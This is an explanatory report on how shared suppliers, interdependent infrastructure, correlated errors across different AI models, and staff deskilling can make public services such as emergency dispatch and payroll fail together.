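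Some services were working normally, but people couldn't use them. Brazil's electronic court systems were running, but lawyers needed codes sent by email to log in and file documents. The National Council of Justice suspended legal deadlines nationwide for both days, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *Após mobilização do Sistema OAB com apoio da OAB RO, CNJ suspende* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *STF suspende prazos processuais após pane em serviços da Microsoft* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court continued to decide cases online.

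In Worcestershire, England, the council's social-care portals had the same problem with login emails, and staff asked people to phone in urgent referrals (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'*, 2026). Some Australian clinics went back to paper prescriptions because doctors couldn't receive the codes for their prescribing software. A list of systems that run on Microsoft 365 could easily have left out the court system, the care portals and the prescribing software.

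AI tools lost access in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the *connectors* that let their assistants read a customer's Microsoft email and calendars. An assistant can't sort a department's incoming mail if it can't reach the mail, even when the AI model is working.

For some users, the disruption lasted longer than the fault. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend, even after Microsoft had begun to restore its own, and reopened them one at a time after checking each. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, explains that once the connection is restored, the customer still has to find out which transactions went through. If an AI agent sent an order just before the connection dropped and never received the confirmation, it might send the order again. Hamilton's services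 were all back by Monday afternoon, more than three days after the outage began, and residents could pay bills at the counter in the meantime.

Most essential work continued. England's NHS Supply Chain, which delivers equipment to hospitals, had delays with incoming orders and some patient forms, but its warehouses and lorries kept operating. Staff could telephone customers, and suppliers could use a separate portal. Hospitals in Toronto lost email but said patient care was unaffected, according to HeadTopics' *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The Straits Times' *Most Microsoft services in S'pore restored after outage* (2026) reported that Singapore's banks lost email but kept their core banking systems.

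These cases suggest that a fault in a widely shared system doesn't have to stop everything that uses it. Email is often assistive because people can telephone instead, but in these cases they could do so only because the fault hadn't also stopped the telephones.

### When one service needs another

A cascading failure can also cut off telephone service. Dispatch depends on the telephone network, which depends on electricity, and payroll depends on banks to deliver the money. How far a failure spreads depends largely on reserves such as batteries, fuel and water in tanks. A mobile-phone mast with a four-hour battery keeps working through a three-hour power cut. In a ten-hour cut, callers lose the mast for six hours, and the dispatch centre receives fewer calls even though all its own equipment works.

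Some services depend on each other, which can turn a chain of dependence into a loop. A power company controls its grid through communications, which need power from the grid. Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) studied such loops in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, citing the Italian blackout of 2003 as an example. Their model has two networks, such as power stations and communication hubs, in which each station depends on one hub and each hub depends on one station. A station or hub works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

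The researchers first remove some stations at random. The hubs that depended on those stations fail, which cuts other hubs off from their network. Stations that relied on the lost hubs then fail too, and the process continues back and forth until no more failures occur.

For networks with random connections, the limit can be calculated exactly. If each point has k links on average, a single network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/k of its points survive the initial damage. Two interdependent networks need about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its points, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 per cent. As the initial damage approaches the limit, the connected part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, about 31 per cent of the points in each network are still working just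 before the limit, and slightly more initial damage leaves almost none.

A pair of networks could therefore look fairly healthy after losing a third of its points and still be close to collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which normally withstand random damage well, become more fragile when they depend on each other, because a major hub may rely on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

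Real infrastructure differs from the model in ways that mostly make it sturdier. A hospital with a generator can work without the grid, and a telephone exchange may have two power supplies. The model leaves out batteries, repair crews and the physics of electricity. Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, used a more realistic model in which communications help operators control the grid during a failure. In all but their most extreme case, closer links between power and communications made the system less vulnerable. So the abrupt collapse is a possibility to test for in a particular system, and the 39 per cent limit shouldn't be applied to any real city.

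The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a real example of a cascade. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced it to rising voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to avoid damage. Some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, roughly 60 per cent of its demand at the time, in about five seconds.

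Other services then began to fail. Trains stopped, many shops couldn't take cards, hospitals switched to generators, and mobile coverage worsened during the afternoon as batteries at the masts ran down. Power had returned almost everywhere by the next morning. The cascade within the grid was far too fast for anybody to stop by hand, but it took hours to reach some of the mobile network, which left time to bring generators to the most important masts. The panel didn't identify AI as a cause, but a dispatch centre whose AI runs in a distant data centre needs power and a working network at both ends.

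### Telling a shared cause from a coincidence

Several AI services failed at nearly the same time on 3 September 2026. According to Tauschek, problems began at 9:26 US Eastern Time for Anthropic's Claude, 9:30 for xAI's Grok and 10:43 for OpenAI's ChatGPT. The main Claude incident ended first, at 12:16, so all three had problems at once for about an hour and a half. Outside monitoring also detected half an hour of failures at Google's Gemini, which Google didn't confirm. If the invented city had bought its three systems from vendors using Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, it could still have lost them all that morning.

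Nobody has shown that the failures had a common cause. An ITWeb (2026) article from a telecoms vendor attributed them to routing errors at ChatGPT, infrastructure problems at Claude and "an outage" at Grok. "An outage" doesn't explain why Grok failed, and when Tauschek wrote, none of the three companies had publicly explained the failures. Stronger evidence against a common cause is that Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and Cloudflare showed no broad outage that day.

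Chance is a more plausible explanation for simultaneous outages than it first appears. Suppose each of the three services has one three-hour outage a week. If the outages happen at random times, all three overlap about once in 20 years. If they happen only during American office hours, when demand is highest, all three overlap about once a year. With one outage a month, the overlap happens about once in 1,600 years at random times and once in 94 years during office hours. Services can therefore fail together more often when their outages fall within the same hours, even if they share no equipment. The weekly rate is invented, but a buyer could do the same calculation with the providers' real outage histories.

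Tauschek also raises the possibility that customers who lost one service moved to the others and overloaded them. Three providers of equal size might each have 20 per cent spare capacity. If one fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, the work at each rises by 50 per cent, which is more than they can handle. Switching providers is a reasonable backup plan for any one customer, but it can't work for all of them at once. The timing fits ChatGPT, which failed more than an hour after Claude, better than Grok, which failed four minutes after Claude. Without traffic data, this explanation remains a guess.

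Two months later, a run of failures in the United States raised the same question. In an Arab News column, Al-Aqidi lists the Microsoft outage on 12 November, a nationwide halt to flight departures on the 13th, problems at banks and United Airlines on the 16th, and a failure in the National Security Agency's classified network on the 17th. According to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, senior security officials told a congressional hearing on the 18th that they had found nothing to connect the failures. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called them separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes.

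The number of outages was nearly normal too. Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said his team had compared the week with the previous 52 and found outages "up a little bit" (MeriTalk, 2026). This is good evidence against a general breakdown but weaker evidence against a shared cause, because failures can coincide far more often without becoming more numerous, as the beta-factor example shows. A count also gives a brief website failure the same weight as a nationwide halt to flights.

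The outages may have had a looser connection. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Nextgov/FCW that most of them appeared to be linked to efforts to fix software vulnerabilities quickly with AI. In Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that companies now use AI to find bugs and sometimes install the fixes too hastily. Clayton told Congress that the rate of patching was increasing, according to The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*.

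If these accounts are right, AI could make unrelated systems fail in the same week by making all their owners change software at once. Clayton linked the National Security Agency's failure to patching, which fits this explanation, but the other cases fit less well. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the company had installed it over several weeks in the summer. Investigators traced the flight halt to newly installed routers. It is reasonable to suspect hurried patching in some of the outages, but nobody has established that it caused all of them.

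### Whether sharing a supplier is still worth it

However, a large shared supplier is often more reliable than the systems it replaces. Microsoft can employ engineers through the night and keep spare data centres, which a small council can't do. Refusing to share a supplier could mean more failures every year in order to avoid a rare fault that stops several services at once.

The objection is often right. Suppose three departments run their own systems, each down on 3 per cent of days, and the failures are independent. A shared supplier would be down on only 0.5 per cent of days, but for all three departments at once. Switching would reduce their combined losses from about 33 service-days a year to between five and six, while joint failures would increase from about one a century to nearly two a year. The shared supplier would still be the better choice unless a day with all three services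 down did more harm than 18 days with one service down.

In November, telephones, paper and open counters probably kept the harm far below that for most public services. The harm could exceed it if the departments had given up those fallbacks, or if the outage outlasted them. The comparison therefore depends on what each department can still do by hand, which a supplier's reliability record doesn't show.

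Leaving a shared supplier doesn't guarantee independence either, because a second supplier, like a backup system, helps only to the extent that it can keep working when the first one fails. McBeth (2026) reported in *Waikato IT outage leaves hospital staff using pen and paper* that the main and backup systems at New Zealand's Waikato Hospital failed at the same moment in July 2026. Staff there and at hospitals in four other towns worked on paper for more than 11 hours.

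Suppliers can also divide their own systems so that a fault stops fewer customers. After the November outage, Microsoft said it would split its gateways into smaller sections and change how Teams traffic moves when something fails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This could keep most of the benefit of a large supplier while reducing the share of failures that hit everyone. But customers would find it hard to check such changes from outside, and a similar safeguard already in the gateways failed during the outage.

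## Why different AI models can make the same mistake

A second supplier may keep running when the first has an outage, but it protects against a wrong answer only if its model gets the same case right. Two models can run in separate data centres and still have learned the same misconception. A city that buys from three developers to guard against outages may therefore have three systems that misread the same emergency call.

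### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 large language models, the type of AI that reads and writes text. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On the one run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

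Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with about two percentage points more agreement, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model was associated with more than five. A city that picks the most accurate model from each of two suppliers might therefore end up with two models whose errors are more similar than if it had picked less accurate ones.

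Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 means that the models always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five smaller models that anyone can download were right only about two-thirds of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

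### Why the errors converge

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text. If thousands of web pages repeat the same wrong first-aid advice, it is probably in every developer's training data.

AI developers also use similar training methods. After the initial training, most adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this step. In one of them, the error correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80. That model's answers became more uniform, but this doesn't show that different companies' models become more alike. Hossain and colleagues tried a related method on three small models and found that the correlation between them fell slightly, though the training was very short. Preference training is a plausible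 cause of errors shared by different companies' models, but nobody has established that it causes them.

Different models may make the same mistakes partly because they are accurate. Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard questions. Some of these apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two models err independently on 5 per cent of two-option questions, and the key is wrong on 3 per cent. Where the key is wrong, both models usually give the right answer and are marked wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated.

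Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10 per cent of the reference answers at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But they used the weaker models, which make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect. The same number of wrong reference answers would matter much more for a model that is right 92 per cent of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance, again from small models. Their errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, and wrong reference answers were not the main source.

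Forecasting avoids the problem because answers can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old models. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The questions dated back to 2019, so some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were almost certain and correct. Removing them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

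Even so, these figures probably overstate how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so all three models' errors include the same outcome. If two people forecast coin tosses and each wrote down 50 per cent plus or minus about ten points of unrelated noise, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, simply because neither could know how the coin would land. The study also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

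### How many opinions ten models are worth

Averaging several independent opinions reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel out. If the errors of N models are equally large and every pair has the correlation ρ (rho), the average of all N is only as reliable as the average of this many independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin and colleagues used the formula to study simulated prediction markets, in which AI traders bet on the answers to questions. Between copies of one model, they measured a correlation of 0.68, averaged over four model families. Ten copies therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent models. This figure applies to a city whose ten vendors have all built on one developer's model. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten count as about 2.2. Adding more models helps little because the result can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation,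 which is about 1.5 for the copies and 2.5 for the different models. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on other work.

Shared mistakes also make voting among models less reliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their votes were equivalent to those of about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if they had been independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

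A dispatch centre is more likely to have one AI and a second model to check it. Suppose each model is wrong in a fraction q of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send an ambulance, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. When the first model is wrong, the chance that the checker is wrong too is q + (1 − q)ρ. If each errs on 5 per cent of calls and the correlation is 0.56, that chance is 58 per cent. The checker then catches about 42 per cent of the first model's errors, whereas an independent checker would catch 95 per cent.

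An average correlation can also hide a group of cases on which the models fail badly. Hossain and colleagues altered up to 20 per cent of the reference answers so that models with a shared bias swung the majority vote to the wrong answer. The correlation between the models' votes fell, and the effective number of models calculated with the formula rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though their majority decisions became less reliable.

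### A silent failure in a dispatch centre

In a hypothetical city, a dispatch AI sorts 600 medical calls a day. It proposes either an ambulance or a nurse line for each call, and a dispatcher confirms the proposal. A model from a different developer checks every decision, and a supervisor reviews the calls on which the two models disagree. About two calls a day concern an older person who has been confused since the day before but isn't in pain. The dispatch AI treats this as a long-standing memory problem and proposes the nurse line, although sudden confusion can be a sign of a serious infection.

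The centre's dashboard looks normal. The system answers calls as quickly as before, and the ambulances the centre sends still arrive on time. Two calls in 600 are too few to visibly change the share going to the nurse line.

The checking model has learned the same association between old age and confusion, so it agrees with nine in ten of these decisions. It flags about one every five days, and each looks like an isolated mistake. An independent checker would flag nearly two a day, and the supervisor would see the pattern within a week. A dispatcher who hesitates over a call sees that both models agree and confirms the proposal.

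The centre's fallback is a set of paper cards that tell call-takers to ask when the confusion began, which would have caught the error on the first day. But nobody uses the cards, because nothing seems to have failed. Five months and about 300 calls later, a hospital doctor asks why so many patients with infections are arriving late. Switching to the second supplier wouldn't fix the error, because its model makes the same one. The city has to use the cards for these calls until somebody corrects the rule, and trace the earlier callers.

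The centre might have tried to protect itself by sending a call to a person whenever the AI reported low confidence. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of how well models sort emergency patients by urgency, suggests that this would often fail. Most of the models reported at least as much confidence when they seriously underestimated a patient's urgency as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported less confidence when they made such errors, so the safeguard might work with them.

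### Finding models that err differently

Knowing who developed a model doesn't help much in predicting its errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than a checker from the same family did. The useful pairings combined a reluctant model with a decisive one, regardless of family.

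Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used models' ordinary writing to look for a better predictor of shared errors. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together, which is greater when the texts have similar patterns. After the researchers adjusted for the characters each model used, pairs with fewer patterns in common shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the answers' meaning didn't help predict this agreement. A buyer could use the method because it needs no access to a model's internal workings, but the relationship is weak (a rank correlation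 of about −0.22). The researchers also didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

Adding more independent models to a panel may make it less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models and the small downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 counted as 3.8 independent models, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent of GPT, Claude and Grok. Using a small model only as a checker would avoid making the vote less accurate, but if it were wrong on a third of cases, it would send the supervisor around 200 of the city's 600 daily calls.

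A buyer also cannot look up the correlation for a particular pair of models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12), while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right.

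### Whether this happens in real services

These results come from test questions, forecasts and simulations, and results in a working public service could differ. The closest to field data is *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 real patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models agreed with the physicians on 61.7 per cent of patients, and others agreed much less often. These scores show how often each model disagreed with the physicians, but not whether different models disagreed on the same patients.

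Local instructions can change which errors a model makes. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), telling models how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral shifted the balance between the two errors. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models on patients' own questions, prompting cut the share of cases whose seriousness Mistral Large 3 underestimated from 32.6 to 9.6 per cent. Giving two systems different instructions could therefore make them more independent. But a city would probably give both systems the same local rules, and then both could fail wherever those rules are unclear. They might also work from the same transcript, so one misheard word could mislead them both.

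Prompting models to differ has had mixed results. Kohli found that rewording the question had almost no effect on the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it from 0.39 to 0.46. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. But *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that a system combining copies of one triage model in different roles underestimated urgency more often.

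Human reviewers are probably more independent than AI models. Kohli estimated that ten people counted as four to six independent judges on the same questions. But reviewers may still share some of the models' misconceptions, since the models learned from human writing. A supervisor who sees only the cases where two models disagree will also miss the errors on which they agree.

A stronger reason for doubt is that these studies gave every model the same questions, whereas dispatch, payroll and water systems do different work. Misreading calls from confused patients would not lead to underpaying nurses. Shared errors are more dangerous when many places use AI for the same service. If 40 dispatch centres used three suppliers whose models all misread these calls, comparing neighbouring centres would not reveal the error. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, with 20 employers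 each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable.

A dispatch centre could measure the correlation between the models' errors directly. It would run a random sample of past calls, including those on which its models agreed, through both suppliers' systems, using its own rules and prompts. Clinicians would use hospital records to decide the right response to each call, without seeing what the models or the dispatcher had chosen. The centre could then count how often both models were wrong, and how often the dispatcher was wrong with them. If each model errs on 5 per cent of calls, a sample of 2,000 would contain about five joint errors if the errors were independent,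 and about 58 if their correlation were 0.56. A sample of 100 would be too small to tell these cases apart, because even at the higher correlation it would contain only about three joint errors on average.

Even among 2,000 calls, only about seven would be about newly confused older people. To find rare errors like these, the centre could start with patients it sent to the nurse line whom the hospital later admitted as emergencies. If the second model would have sent an ambulance to most of them, it is worth paying for as a check. The centre would need to repeat this test after every major update to either model, since the new version may make different mistakes.

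## How staff lose the ability to run a service by hand

In the dispatch example, the paper cards would have exposed the error about confused patients on the first day, but only if somebody still knew how to use them. A service can lose that ability in several ways. Staff may get out of practice, experienced people may leave without being replaced, and new staff may never learn the manual method. The office may throw out its forms, local records and spare equipment. Demand can also grow until only the automated system can handle it, even if staff keep their skills. Researchers have studied lack of practice far more than the other causes, although it is probably the easiest to fix.

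### Why the leftover work is the hardest

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a screen, Bainbridge argued, a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. The fault that stopped the automation may also call for unusual actions and more skill than normal.

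Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. In manually run plants, some operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this before taking control. Similarly, a dispatcher who has placed every ambulance that evening knows which crews are about to become free, but one who has only confirmed the AI's proposals may have to radio each crew to find out while calls keep coming in.

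Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or to have them practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

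Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and few studies have directly measured AI's effect on skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations before and after the doctors started using AI.

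In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which might have returned to normal after an unusually good few months. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in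 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggested that doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the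 skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, three of the Polish study's researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Their odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although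 the two studies counted different growths.

The Polish trial also tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial tested them after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain their skills once the AI is removed. If so, a sudden outage would come when staff were least able to work without AI, since they were relying on it the day before, while a supplier's permanent withdrawal would give them time to recover.

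A third study complicates this explanation. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the doctors with high detection rates continued to improve in their unassisted examinations over three years, while the others showed no significant change. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors had kept using AI, but three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

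In all three studies, the doctors still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves. The results are therefore most relevant to a dispatcher who answers every call while an AI makes suggestions, and much less relevant to a payroll clerk who hasn't calculated a wage for six years.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have long relied on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though they were somewhat rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said they let their minds wander when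 the automation was flying did worse on such tasks.

Manual skills can deteriorate too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, which supports Bainbridge's point that an expert can become a novice again.

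If dispatch is similar, call-takers will probably still remember how to fill in a card after several years. They may find it harder to keep track of the whole city in their heads, with nine ambulances moving and three calls waiting. A manager who checks only whether staff can fill in the card would miss this loss.

### People who leave and people who never learn

A dispatch centre can lose its manual skills even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 40 dispatchers can work from paper cards when their centre adopts AI, 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements learn only the new system. After five years, 18 of the original 40 remain, and after ten years, eight. The centre still employs 40 people, so its staffing figures don't show the change.

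*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, the loss of an ability a person already had, from *never-skilling*, in which a person doesn't develop the ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. A dispatcher who has forgotten the cards may need a few shifts to recover, while one who never learned them needs a full course and an instructor. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in the automated plants of the early 1980s. Their operators had learned their skills under manual control, but later operators would not have that experience, and she doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace it.

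How newcomers use the AI seems to matter. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising later scored 17 per cent lower than other students in an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers had no such deficit. The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors, who found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, their results were not significantly different from before. However, each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and three did 25 or fewer in its last phase.

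### Phoenix, a payroll system without AI

Canada's federal government let many of its experienced pay staff go before Phoenix, the system replacing them, was working. Phoenix was ordinary payroll software that IBM had adapted from a commercial product. Because it wasn't AI, the case is evidence about removing staff but not about how often AI fails.

Canada's Phoenix pay project began in 2009. The government wanted to replace a 40-year-old pay system and move the pay work of 46 departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected to save about C$70 million a year. According to the Auditor General of Canada's 2018 report, *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, about 1,200 pay advisers in those departments lost their positions, while the new centre had about 550 employees. Many experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi.

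The smaller workforce could cope only if the pay software, Phoenix, did more of the work. In 2012, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Managers kept to the budget by removing or postponing functions, including some needed to process retroactive pay. They also cancelled a pilot. Phoenix started in two stages, in February and April 2016, and soon paid about 290,000 employees. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

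By mid-2017, about 150,000 employees had uncorrected pay problems, according to the Auditor General's report *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million. The government opened more pay offices and more than doubled the workforce it had just reduced. It initially expected repairs to cost about C$540 million over three years, which the Auditor General considered too low. By 2024, the total was well over C$3 billion, and several hundred thousand transactions remained in the backlog.

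Even a modest shortage of staff can produce a large backlog. Suppose a pay centre receives 1,000 requests each working day and can process 900. After a year of 250 working days, 25,000 requests are waiting. To clear them within the next year, the centre must process 1,100 a day, 22 per cent more than it can now. Hiring may reduce output at first, because new advisers make more mistakes and need help from experienced ones. Each wrong payment also creates another request.

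The Canadian case shows that hiring people back is a slow way to recover. How much harm the staff cuts did by themselves is unclear from this case, because the software was also incomplete and poorly tested. A department that moves to AI payroll could avoid having to rehire by keeping its advisers until the new system has run correctly for several pay periods, including one with retroactive pay.

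### Paper, equipment and rising demand

A manual method also needs current information. If 12 per cent of the invented city's 30,000 employees start, leave or change grade each year, a staff list printed a year ago would be wrong for about 3,600 of them. The list is easy to reprint while the payroll system works, but may be impossible to reprint on the day the system stops. Similarly, a centre that sells its spare radios saves a little money but may have to wait months for new ones.

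Growing demand, like Snohomish County's, can make the fallback inadequate even if the centre keeps everything else it needs to work by hand. The staff of a hypothetical dispatch centre could sort 400 medical calls a day by hand. The centre received 380 a day when it bought the AI and now receives 600. Even if every former dispatcher came back with their skills intact, they couldn't sort a third of the calls. The AI may have contributed to the growth, since people report more minor problems when somebody answers quickly.

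### The "enrichment paradox" model

*The enrichment paradox*, a paper from March 2026, uses two equations to describe how people lose skill as they hand work to AI. H is human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to the AI, and K is the AI's ability on the same scale as human skill. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets somebody with no skill start again. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

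The share of delegated tasks changes at the rate

γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI's ability (K) exceeds their own (H) and when others are delegating too. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. This creates a feedback loop because delegation reduces people's skill, which makes delegating more attractive.

The researchers simulated 100 people who followed these rules with some random variation. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at an AI ability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The paper puts the threshold, where skill falls most steeply, at about 0.85.

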